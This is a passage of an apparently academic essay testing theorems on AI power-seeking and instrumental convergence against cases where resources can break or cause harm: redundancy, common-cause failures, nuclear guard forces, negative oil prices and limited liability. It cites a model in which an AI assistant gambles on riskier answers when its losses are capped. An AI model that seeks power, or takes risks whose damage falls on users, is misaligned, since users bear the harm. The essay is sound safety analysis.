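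The risk of getting a resource and the risk of keeping it combine, so the higher one is, the lower the other must be for every agent to accept the gamble. In the three-outcome example, if a failed gamble also leads to the third outcome, every agent accepts as long as $(1-p)(1-h)$ exceeds 20/27. A 10 percent risk in getting the resource then leaves room for about an 18 percent risk while holding it. An analysis that counts only the risk of getting the resource will therefore overstate how many agents want it.

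Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to make any outcome certain. Real agents would have at most nearly absolute power, but he argues that this makes little difference, because both the value of a position and the probability that a random agent chooses it vary continuously with the lotteries it offers.

He is right about value, since a small risk lowers it only slightly, but the barge is a counterexample to the claim about choices. A robot with a perfect motor has absolute power over its three outcomes, and a robot whose motor almost never jams has nearly absolute power. Yet the probability of choosing the motor drops from 2/3 to 1/3 when it can jam. Robots that could already secure their favourite outcome are indifferent to a perfect motor, and the slightest risk makes them refuse it. Nearly absolute power remains very attractive to an agent that can currently secure little, but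 an agent that can already get what it wants has a reason to refuse it.

### Relabelled outcomes

Inclusion and interiority rank few pairs of positions, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's third definition, permuted inclusion, ranks more pairs. Under this definition, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, one position gives at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's.

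By Proposition 3, this ranking is weakly but not strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, one action gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three outcomes. The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the first action's lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so the second action counts as giving more power. But an agent takes the first action if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second action if it prefers the second outcome to the first. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second action more likely to be chosen.

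Relabelling does not help with a spreading loss, because it cannot increase the number of outcomes a robot can secure with certainty. The robot without a motor can secure either of two outcomes, while the robot with the unreliable motor can secure only the island. However, if relabelled copies of the old lotteries lie strictly inside the new set, the new position can again carry some hazards, and by Tarsney's Proposition 4 a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.

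### Free abilities and free information

Gallow objects that "cost-free abilities" are harmless merely by definition. Tarsney answers that his first two propositions are elementary but not tautologies. They show that agents may accept losses and risks to gain power. They also apply to more specific goals, such as survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing.

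Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever stand in his first two relations. In defence, he points to Good's theorem, which people still find informative even though information is almost never literally free.

Good's theorem concerns an agent that can either choose an act now or first learn the result of an experiment. Let $g(k,j)$ be the expected utility of act $j$ if the result is $k$, multiplied by the probability of that result. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to one inequality:

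$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \ \ge\ \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it must pick one act for all of them. The left side is strictly greater unless one act is best for every result.

Ahmed and Salow illustrate this in *Don't Look Now* with a bet that gains a dollar if a racehorse wins and loses a dollar if it doesn't. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80 percent of the time after such a forecast and 30 percent otherwise. Betting without hearing the tip gains 10 cents on average, while betting only after a favourable tip gains 30 cents.

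The theorem has conditions like those for a harmless holding. Ahmed and Salow explain that "free" excludes every kind of cost, and that making the observation must not affect whether the agent's later acts succeed. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. His test damaged the match he needed, much as a spreading loss damages something else the agent needs.

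Information can also be impossible to discard. In one case from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, learning who the villain is spoils a crime novel, and the reader can't choose to forget. Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game in which a player earns 2 if both sides are ignorant and at most 1.5 if she learns the true state and her opponent knows she has learned it. Leonard Savage, whom Wheeler cites, defended the value of information by saying that "the person is free to ignore the observation", but ignoring it wouldn't help this player, because her opponent would still expect her to use it.

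The comparison with Good's theorem therefore supports Tarsney's interiority result better than his inclusion result. Information worth 20 cents is still worth having if it costs one cent, and an agent with a margin can likewise tolerate a small hazard. But inclusion allows ties, as with information that would never change a decision and so isn't worth even one cent. In those cases, a small cost or hazard can reverse the choice.

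### Leaving less to chance

Gallow also studies agents with random goals, but he assigns a degree of desire to each "world", a complete way things might turn out. In most of his results, a world includes what the agent did, so an agent may care whether it kept petrol in the cellar even if the petrol never burned.

This affects the imitation argument, because if an agent with petrol copies the plan of an agent without it, the two still end up in different worlds, so neither act's lotteries can include the other's. Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions and concedes that no goal could then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because an agent with unknown goals is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it.

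Gallow assumes that an agent's desire for one world is independent of its desire for another, that all worlds have the same average desirability, and that desires are spread symmetrically around that average. It follows (Proposition 3) that a random agent facing a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric random quantities, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This is true even if one act is to pick up a bomb that explodes 99 percent of the time, because a random agent is as likely to prefer the explosion as to prefer avoiding it.

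With three or more acts, a bias appears. Gallow measures how little an act $A$ leaves to chance by the magnitude of its probabilities:

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent does $A$. A certain act has a magnitude of 1. A holding with a 10 percent chance of breaking, which leads to one world if it works and another if it breaks, has a magnitude of $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.906.

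By Proposition 4, if the desirability of every world follows the same normal distribution, an act with a higher magnitude is more likely to be the agent's favourite. A gamble's value is an average of the desirability of several worlds, so it is less likely to be extreme. An act with a wider spread of possible values is more likely to be either the best or the worst of several.

The bias against the breakable holding is small. If the agent can also choose either of two certain acts, it takes the holding 32.4 percent of the time and each certain act 33.8 percent of the time. At a 50 percent chance of breaking, the magnitude is 0.707 and the agent still takes the holding 30.4 percent of the time. Under Gallow's Proposition 5, the agent takes each act in a three-way choice at least 25 percent of the time.

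The formula uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, not what happens to the agent, so the bias is against uncertainty rather than breakage. A holding with a 90 percent chance of breaking has the same magnitude, 0.906, as one with a 10 percent chance, and a holding that is certain to explode counts the same as one that is certain to succeed. With the same probabilities, the formula also treats confined losses the same as losses that spread.

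This is largely due to the independence assumption. Commenters on Gallow's online draft objected that agents should value similar worlds similarly. If an agent loses only the resource, its world closely resembles the one where it never had the resource, so the two should have similar value. A world where a fire has destroyed everything the agent cares about should rank low for nearly every goal. Both corrections require information about how desires are related, which Gallow deliberately leaves out.

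### More choices later

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take a different prize on each of five days, but taking one ends the game. If it values each prize independently, it will take the first only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five.

This bias favours resources that have several uses, even breakable ones. Suppose an agent can take one certain outcome or acquire a tool that offers a choice between two others. If the tool breaks before the agent can choose, it gets a fourth outcome. With normally distributed desires, the agent acquires the tool 66.7 percent of the time if the tool never breaks, 65.6 percent if it breaks one time in ten, and 59.3 percent if it breaks half the time.

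The share is always at least half because, by Proposition 3, a plan to acquire the tool and use it in one particular way is as likely as not to beat the certain prize, and a second use can only raise that chance. The result can change if declining the tool also leaves the agent with several options, as in the fuel-tank example.

In a reply to a comment on his online draft, Gallow describes the same conflict for power-seeking plans in general. There are more of these plans, which favours them, but they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example, in which an agent could improve its technology early on and use it for a million steps.

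The commenter replied that comparing complete plans is the wrong test. Two plans may be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all of the best plans begin with the same step, such as improving technology. That is a good objection to using Proposition 3 against instrumental convergence, which concerns the first step. For the same reason, breakage matters more than Proposition 3 alone suggests, since a tool that breaks can spoil every plan that begins with acquiring it.

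A bias towards more choices can also make an agent reckless. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play up to ten times and chooses a complete plan at the start, with every plan equally likely. Only one of the eleven plans is to stop immediately, so the agent pulls the trigger at least once with probability 10/11. If it plans to play all ten rounds, it has about a 16 percent chance of surviving. The bias against chance makes the agent less likely to choose the longer plans but doesn't remove the effect.

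Keeping a dangerous resource has the same structure. In each period the agent risks losing everything, and if it survives and still has the resource, it gets another choice about whether to use it. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, points out that favouring options is different from maximising the chance that those options remain. An agent with this bias might accumulate volatile fuel for the choices it could bring, while an agent that protected its existing options would use the fuel at once or leave it alone.

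## Spare units: when breakage calls for more and when for fewer

The theorems so far compare having a resource with not having it, but warnings about power-seeking are mostly about quantity. Bostrom's superintelligence expands beyond one star system and uses some of its spare matter for backup systems. Breakage could lead an agent to want more units of a resource or fewer. A hiker whose torch batteries keep dying will pack more of them, but someone whose gas cylinders might leak will want fewer in the kitchen.

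Suppose an agent has a job that needs one working unit, such as a pump or an engine, and it holds $n$ of them. Each unit has a probability $p$ of failing before the job is done. The best number of units depends on whether they fail separately or together, and on what a failing unit damages. (Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published results.)

### Units that fail separately

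If failures are independent and every loss is confined, the job fails only if all the units fail. The agent therefore succeeds with probability

$$1 - p^n.$$

Here breakage can increase demand. An agent that wants a 99.9 percent chance of success needs one unit if units never fail, three if $p = 0.1$, six if $p = 0.3$, and 66 if $p = 0.9$.

If units cost something, demand eventually falls as they become more likely to fail. Suppose the job is worth 100, each unit costs 5, and each fails independently with probability $p$. The $n$th unit raises the chance of success by $p^{n-1}(1-p)$, the probability that all earlier units fail and this one works. The agent buys one unit if units never fail, two at $p = 0.1$, four at $p = 0.5$ and seven at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.94$ it buys only three, and above 0.95 it buys none, because even the first unit is then worth less than its price.

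Engineers call the use of spare units redundancy. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces it to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to get reliable results from computers built from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer points out that redundancy also lets engineers argue for levels of reliability they could never confirm by testing. If one unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent.

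### Units that fail together

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four of its engines stopped. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud.

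The ash was a common cause. If such an event has probability $c$ and destroys every unit, and the units otherwise fail independently, the agent succeeds with probability

$$(1-c)(1-p^n).$$

The agent cannot do better than $1-c$, however many units it has. With $p = 0.1$, 40 independent units would give the $10^{-40}$ chance of breakdown that Hobson imagined for a mature AI. But if a single event has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying them all, the AI's chance of breaking down is at least that high, even with a million units.

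The extra units are still harmless, because each one raises $1-p^n$ and doesn't change $c$. But if a bigger stockpile attracts more thieves, as the gold bar did, an extra unit can do harm. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.01$, a third unit is a net loss if it raises $c$ by more than about 0.9 percentage points. A fourth adds less protection, so it is a net loss if it raises $c$ by more than about 0.09 points.

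Reliability engineers often describe common causes with the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction $\beta$ of each unit's failures to events that disable the whole group. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give a formula for two identical safety devices, either of which can do the job. Each device has a rate $\lambda$ of failures that nobody notices until the next test, and the time between tests is $\tau$. The average probability that both are dead when needed is approximately

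$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

If $\lambda\tau$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a single device is dead about 0.5 percent of the time. Adding a second device would cut that fraction by a factor of 150 if failures were independent, but by a factor of only about 9.5 with common causes included. Common causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is realistic, since Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts common causes at about a tenth of all failures. Jones concludes that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

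The beta-factor model underestimates the reliability of larger groups because it assumes that every common cause destroys every unit. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found that the model works well for pairs but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with more spares. They counted 20 versions of the model, many of them attempts to fix this. An older, more general model, which Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, allows a separate shock for each possible subset of units, so one event might destroy two units out of four.

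*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy* (Harden, 2017) shows how much difference partial shocks make. Harden assumed that a spacecraft communication line had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and used data on common causes of failure from nuclear power plants because there was too little from space launches. Adding a second line reduced the chance of total failure to 1 in 14,300, compared with 1 in a million if the lines had failed independently. Eight lines reduced it to 1 in 233,200. Each line after the fourth reduced the risk by less than one percent of the single-line risk, but none increased it.

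Giving spare units different designs can make them less likely to fail from the same cause. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one, and on its first flight in 1996 the same software error shut both down within milliseconds of each other. A third identical computer would have shut down too. Downer reports experiments in which units of different design were safer together than identical ones, though not as safe as fully independent units would have been. Some causes, such as birds, storms and careless mechanics, can disable engines of any design.

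### Units that destroy each other

Now suppose that a share $q$ of failures ruins everything, as when an engine explodes and brings down the aircraft. The agent succeeds if no unit fails in this way and the units don't all fail harmlessly. That has probability

$$(1-pq)^n - \big(p(1-q)\big)^n.$$

The first term is the probability that nothing explodes. This includes cases where every unit fails without exploding, so the second term subtracts their probability. The table compares the three formulas when $p = 0.1$, the common-cause probability is $c = 0.01$, and the share of failures that are ruinous is $q = 0.05$.

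| Number of units | Independent, confined | With a common cause | With ruinous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.00% | 89.10% | 90.00% |
| 2 | 99.00% | 98.01% | 98.10% |
| 3 | 99.90% | 98.90% | 98.42% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.99% | 98.01% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.00% | 95.11% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.00% | 60.58% |

When a failing unit can ruin the job, the best number of units is three, even if units are free. A fourth unit would save the job about 8 times in 10,000, when the other three all fail harmlessly and it works, but would ruin the job about 49 times in 10,000, when the other three would have succeeded and it explodes.

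Correlated failure and spreading failure can look the same afterwards, since all the units are gone in both cases, but only spreading failure makes a further unit harmful. An extra engine on an aircraft makes an engine explosion more likely but has no effect on the chance of a volcanic eruption. Adding a common cause with probability $c$ to the formula for ruinous failures would multiply every entry in the last column by $1-c$, which would lower the chance of success without changing the best number of units.

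Downer gives an example with much less reliable engines. Each has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The formula gives a 2.8 percent chance of disaster with two engines and about 3.9 percent with four, so two are safer. In a similar calculation, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, the political scientist Scott Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy all the other engines. Two engines are then best for any $p$ between 0 and 1, because a second engine lowers the chance of disaster whenever fewer than half of failures destroy the others, but at 40 percent a third always raises it. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

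The mathematics is older than either example. Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan worked it out in *Optimum Redundancy When Components Are Subject to Two Kinds of Failure* (1963), which Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) cite as a notable use of operations research in reliability theory. A standard example is a set of switches in parallel, any of which can complete a circuit. If one sticks open, the others can still complete the circuit, but if one sticks closed, the others cannot stop the current. Each extra switch protects against the first fault but adds another chance of the second, so some finite number of switches is best.

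Reliability theory has its own version of the claim that resources never hurt. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* defines a coherent system as one in which every component matters and replacing a failed component with a working one never makes the system fail. It says that this rules out cases where an added spare causes failure, and that "every physically meaningful system design should be coherent". But the definition compares a working component with a failed one, not with an empty space. An aircraft whose engines can explode satisfies it, because replacing an exploded engine with a working one never makes the aircraft fail. Concluding that a spare is harmless also requires assuming that a failed spare is no worse than no spare, which is again the condition of confined loss.

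Sometimes a different arrangement makes adding units worthwhile again. Suppose each switch sticks open with probability 0.095 and sticks closed with probability 0.005, as in the table's last column. If any closed switch completes the circuit, the most reliable design has three switches and works 98.42 percent of the time. But with five switches wired so that current flows only when at least two are closed, one stuck switch no longer matters, and the circuit works 99.94 percent of the time. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems (subject to 2 failure modes)* (1991) studies designs in which the engineer chooses both the number of components and how many faults the system can tolerate. It proves that no pair of choices maximizes average profit. This might be because, if faults are independent and not too common, a larger group with a suitable threshold is always more reliable. The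 remedy works only for faults that do their damage through the wiring, so it doesn't help when a unit explodes.

### Guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also become less alert because they expected colleagues to deal with any trouble, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who felt safer might also take greater risks.

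Sagan uses the term "common-mode error" for both the danger from a disloyal guard and the exploding engine. This is confusing, because many engineers reserve such terms for failures with a shared cause. One definition that Rausand and Lundteigen quote explicitly excludes failures that cascade from one component to another. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) separates failures that one unit induces in another from failures with a common external cause, and argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. A disloyal guard belongs with the exploding engine, because hiring more guards creates more chances of hiring a traitor.

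One traitor is less likely to ruin everything in a larger force. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compares forces of five and twenty guards, each facing three attackers. A single traitor could decide the fight in the smaller force but probably not in the larger one. A larger force can also ensure that nobody is ever alone with anything critical. In the formula, $q$ falls as $n$ rises, for much the same reason that five switches can tolerate a fault that would defeat three.

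Bunn also shows how much Sagan's result on shirking depends on the curve Sagan assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough, two guards succeed 84 percent of the time, five succeed 56 percent of the time, and six never succeed. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there well past fifteen guards.

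Adding guards may even make each guard perform better. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a bigger force might make them more willing to fight. Bunn concludes that Sagan had shown that the size of guard forces needs careful thought, not that they should stay small. There was no public data on how strong any of these effects were, although Bunn thought mock attacks could supply some.

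Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. As managers hired guards, security improved at first, but infiltrators made it fall before it reached the level the managers wanted. Shirking made the decline worse. Greater risk-taking did not make security fall by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation holds the capacity to supervise guards constant while the force grows, so each new guard is a possible infiltrator and also makes infiltration easier. That assumption is reasonable for a rushed expansion, but a site that hired supervisors along with guards could avoid much of the decline.

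Shirking and overconfidence also differ from explosions because they come from how people respond to having spares. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, four managers at the company that made its booster rockets stopped supporting a postponement after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold had stiffened both seals. Sagan reads this as redundancy encouraging a risk. An agent that had correctly estimated this common cause of failure would not have been misled, and could have ignored the second seal in deciding when to launch.

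### Very large holdings

With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, an agent that needs one working unit wants three. An agent that can use every unit it has will want many more. Suppose each working unit is worth 1, and a ruinous failure reduces the whole stock to nothing. The expected value of $n$ units is

$$n(1-p)(1-pq)^{n-1},$$

because a unit counts only if it works and none of the others ruins everything. This is highest at around $n = 1/(pq)$, or 200 units, which are worth about 66 on average. A thousand units are worth only about 6. An agent with an unlimited use for resources should therefore still stop at 200, if all the units threaten each other. The limit applies to the number that share one fate, so an agent that could keep separate stocks of 200 could go on adding stocks.

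The result changes again if a failure leaves the stock intact but destroys something else that can be lost only once. Suppose an agent has a house worth 1,000, and each unit brings in 1 but has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the house. The first unit earns 1 and adds 5 in expected damage. At 322 units the agent expects to be about 479 worse off than with none. By then the house has about an 80 percent chance of being destroyed, so each further unit adds less expected damage than it earns. The agent breaks even at around 993 units and expects to gain about 1,000 from 2,000 of them. If there is a limit to what the agent can lose, a resource can therefore be harmful in small amounts and profitable in very large ones, which gives the agent reason to hold either none of it or an enormous amount.

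### When risk aversion matters

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion doesn't change the best number of units for a single job that either succeeds or fails, provided units are free, because every agent that prefers success will maximize its probability.

Risk aversion also can't make a free unit harmful if its loss is confined, because the agent always ends up with at least as much as it would have had without the unit. But risk aversion does affect how much an agent minds units failing from a common cause. Suppose 100 units each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The agent expects to keep 90 whether the units fail separately or all at once, so an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent. If utility is the square root of the number of working units, the agent values units that fail separately about as much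 as 90 units that are certain to work, but it values units that fail all at once only as much as 81.

When failures spread through the stock, risk aversion directly lowers the best number of units to hold. In the example where 200 units maximized the average, an agent with square-root utility should stop at about 100.

Risk can make people save more. In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990), Miles Kimball showed that this depends on prudence, and that disliking risk is not enough. He measured prudence by $-u'''/u''$, where $u$ is the agent's utility from consumption and the primes stand for derivatives. The value of one more unit to a prudent agent rises faster and faster as the agent becomes poorer, so a possible bad year raises the expected value of savings by more than an equally likely good year lowers it.

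For example, suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 100 now and will receive another 100 next year. With no interest and no preference for consuming sooner, it saves nothing. If next year's income will instead be 50 or 150 with equal probability, it saves about 11. An agent with quadratic utility is also risk-averse, but it still saves nothing because its $u'''$ is zero.

In that example the risk is to something other than the savings. When the savings themselves can break, an agent may store more, less or the same amount. Suppose an agent has 100 and no future income, and there is an even chance that half of what it stores will spoil. If nothing could spoil, it would store 50. With logarithmic utility it still stores 50. With the more risk-averse utility function $-1/x$ it stores about 55, to make up for the expected loss, and with the less risk-averse $\sqrt{x}$ it stores about 42,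 because each stored unit now yields less on average. All three agents are prudent in Kimball's sense, so prudence alone does not determine whether the risk of spoilage makes an agent store more.

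## Discarding, isolating or walking away from a harmful holding

An agent that finds itself with a harmful holding can usually do something about it. Immediate free disposal would solve the problem completely, but dangerous things are often slow or expensive to get rid of. The agent may have to wait, pay someone, or build a wall around the danger, or it may be able to walk away and leave the damage to other people. (Calculations without a named source are again illustrations, not published results.)

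### Options and obligations

An agent may use or ignore an option, such as a voucher for a free tonne of gravel, but it has to carry out an obligation, such as an order for a tonne of gravel due to arrive on the drive on Tuesday.

Suppose one contract allows its owner to buy a barrel of oil for \$20 next month, and another requires its owner to do so. If a barrel is then worth $P$ dollars, the first contract is worth $\max(P - 20,\, 0)$ and the second is worth $P - 20$. The first can never be worth less than zero because its owner can choose not to buy, just as free disposal keeps a bundle from losing value when Yang adds an unwanted object to it. The second can be worth any negative amount if $P$ can. The imitation argument assumes that the richer agent can ignore its holding and do whatever the poorer agent does. An obligation can prevent this. For example, the owner of the gravel cannot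 copy a poorer agent that does nothing on Tuesday.

Many holdings combine an option with an obligation. An oil well gives its owner the right to pump oil and the duty to plug the well afterwards. A buyer takes on both, but according to Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle*, the seller remains liable if the buyer doesn't do the clean-up. After the oil companies Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt, earlier owners of their wells faced the clean-up costs.

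### Waiting and paying

If an agent needs $L$ periods to get rid of a holding, the holding may fail in the meantime. With a hazard rate of $h$ and damage of $D$, the expected damage before discounting is

$$\left[1-(1-h)^L\right]D.$$

For the holding with $h = 0.02$ and $D = 60$, the average loss is 1.2 for a delay of one period, about 11 for ten periods, and about 52 for 100 periods, which is close to the loss of 60 from certain failure.

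The agent can reduce this loss by using the holding while it waits. If the holding still yields 1 per period, the agent expects to earn about 9.1 over the ten periods, so it ends up only about 1.8 worse off than if it had never had the holding. This doesn't help if the agent has to stop using the holding to dispose of it, as when a factory has to drain a tank before anyone will take it away.

Disposal may instead be immediate but carry a fee. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping this holding forever is worth −6.7, so the agent should dispose of it if the fee is below 6.7 and keep it if the fee is higher.

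A weaker version of the imitation argument covers both cases. Suppose disposal costs $k$ and takes $L$ periods, and that keeping the holding costs nothing in the meantime apart from the risk of failure. The agent can start disposing of it at once and copy the poorer agent from then on, so

$$V(x,r) \ \ge\ V(x,\varnothing) - k - \left[1-(1-h)^L\right]D.$$

The claim that a resource never hurts an agent then becomes the claim that it never hurts by more than the burden of getting rid of it. That burden is small for an unwanted piano but could be enormous for spent nuclear fuel.

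Disposing of a harmful resource prevents the damage from its failure only if it is done before the failure. If stored petrol explodes and destroys a house, clearing away the ashes doesn't bring the house back, even if the clearing is free. Disposal afterwards helps only if the remains would keep doing harm, as a leaking tanker wreck does.

### A negative price for oil

The cost of disposal can rise sharply when many owners want to get rid of the same thing. On 20 April 2020, the price of a widely traded contract for US crude oil fell below zero for the first time since trading began in 1983. According to the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, the price fell from \$17.73 a barrel at the start of the session to −\$37.63 at settlement. Anyone who still held the contract when it expired the next day had to accept 1,000 barrels of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. At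 the settlement price, a holder had to pay somebody \$37,630 to take over a single contract.

The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and producers were filling tanks with what they couldn't sell. In *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that the tanks at Cushing were 76 percent full, but noted that other firms might already have leased some of the remaining space. Traders without storage still had to deal with the oil.

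Most traders had closed their positions in time. The CFTC counted 634,727 open contracts at the beginning of April and 108,593 at the start of the session when the price collapsed. The contract settled at \$10.01 the next day, so a trader who could hold it for one more day did far better than one who sold at the bottom.

Nothing was wrong with the oil itself. Every contract for delivery in a later month still had a positive price, and the EIA concluded that negative prices were mainly confined to the financial market. It is unclear how much of the fall the storage shortage caused. The regulator's staff did not identify a root cause, and Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called their work "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason. The episode does show that an obligation to accept a normally valuable resource can be worth much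 less than nothing.

The fall also exposed an assumption in the Black-Merton-Scholes model, which traders use to price options. The model takes the logarithm of a commodity's price, so it cannot handle negative prices. Twelve days before the fall, the exchange's owner had announced plans to let traders switch to the Bachelier model, which allows them. Like some of the theorems about power-seeking, the Black-Merton-Scholes model works only if an asset can never be a burden.

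### Agents that cannot lose more than they have

Limited liability caps the losses an agent bears, and any excess falls on others or on no one. This gives the agent another way to deal with a harmful holding, which is to let the damage happen and bear only part of the loss.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study what such a cap does to an agent that simply wants as much reward as possible. They use a "survival bandit", a model in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. It has a budget $b$. Positive rewards add to the budget and negative rewards reduce it, and if it reaches zero the agent has to stop for good. Since the agent cannot lose more than its budget, an outcome with reward $R$ gives it only $\max(-b, R)$. If $v_t(b)$ is the reward the agent expects from step $t$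 onwards, then

$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R)\big] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b'),$$

where $b'$ is the budget after the next step. The first term is the effect of limited liability, and it favours gambling, because the agent gets all of a gain but only part of a large loss. The second term counts future rewards only if the agent survives to collect them, so it favours caution.

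Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a customer's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied customer is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which leaves the customer neutral, or give one of two answers. A moderate answer satisfies the customer 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. An extremely detailed answer satisfies the customer 95 percent of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied. The table shows the expected rewards, first without a cap and then in the last round with a budget of 10.

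| Action | Expected reward with no cap | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best without the cap. The cap makes a loss of 100 count the same as a loss of 20, so the assistant prefers the answer that fails less often, even though its failures are five times as bad. In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

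The assistant becomes cautious when it has a small budget and many rounds ahead. Suppose surviving the current round is worth $v$ in future rewards. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer earns 8 more than asking for detail but has a 5 percent chance of ending the conversation, so asking is better when $0.05v > 8$, or $v > 160$. Rewards of 7 per round add up to 160 in about 23 rounds. In the full model, the switch takes more rounds, somewhere between 100 and 200, because a satisfied customer also leaves the assistant with a bigger budget for the next round.

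Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both results. With little budget and little time left, the agent chooses whichever action has the best upside, regardless of how bad the failures are. With little budget and a long future, it chooses the action most likely to keep it going, even if it gives up considerable immediate reward. An agent with a large enough budget instead maximizes its ordinary expected reward, and the budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches.

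Their paper also contains what looks like a resource that harms its owner. Close to the end, the reward an agent can still expect falls as its budget grows. In the assistant's last round it is 9 at a budget of 10, 8.5 at 20, and 7 at 50, because an agent with more has more to lose. But the agent's expected final budget rises from 19 to 28.5 to 57. The extra budget hurts only an agent that values new rewards but not the budget it already has.

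### Losing the item or losing everything

The imitation argument works again if the most an agent can lose from a holding is the holding itself. A holding can still harm the agent if its losses are capped only at everything it owns, as in the survival bandit.

To see the difference, suppose that the agent cannot discard the holding from the earlier examples, which does damage of 60 when it fails.

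| Most the agent can lose besides the holding | Value of the holding to the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 |
| 30 | 13.4 |
| 55 | −3.4 |
| 60 or more | −6.7 |

The holding is harmless only if the agent can lose at most 50, so a rich agent should want to get rid of a holding that a poor agent would gladly keep. The claim that resources never hurt is true for any agent with nothing else to lose, but it becomes less reliable as the agent acquires other things.

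The largest possible loss must include what the agent would have earned if it had survived. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) criticizes the standard economic model of limited liability for counting a company's present assets but ignoring its future profits and its owners' other aims. An agent with no money now but good long-term prospects has a lot to lose, which is why long horizons make the agents in the survival bandit careful.

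The same legal arrangement can limit one party's loss to a single holding and leave another party at risk of losing everything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes putting AI agents inside companies called A-corps. Under this scheme, a human owner would normally lose at most the value of their stake, though existing legal doctrines could make owners pay more in some cases. The company could still lose everything it has through a disastrous purchase.

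### Damage that falls on other people

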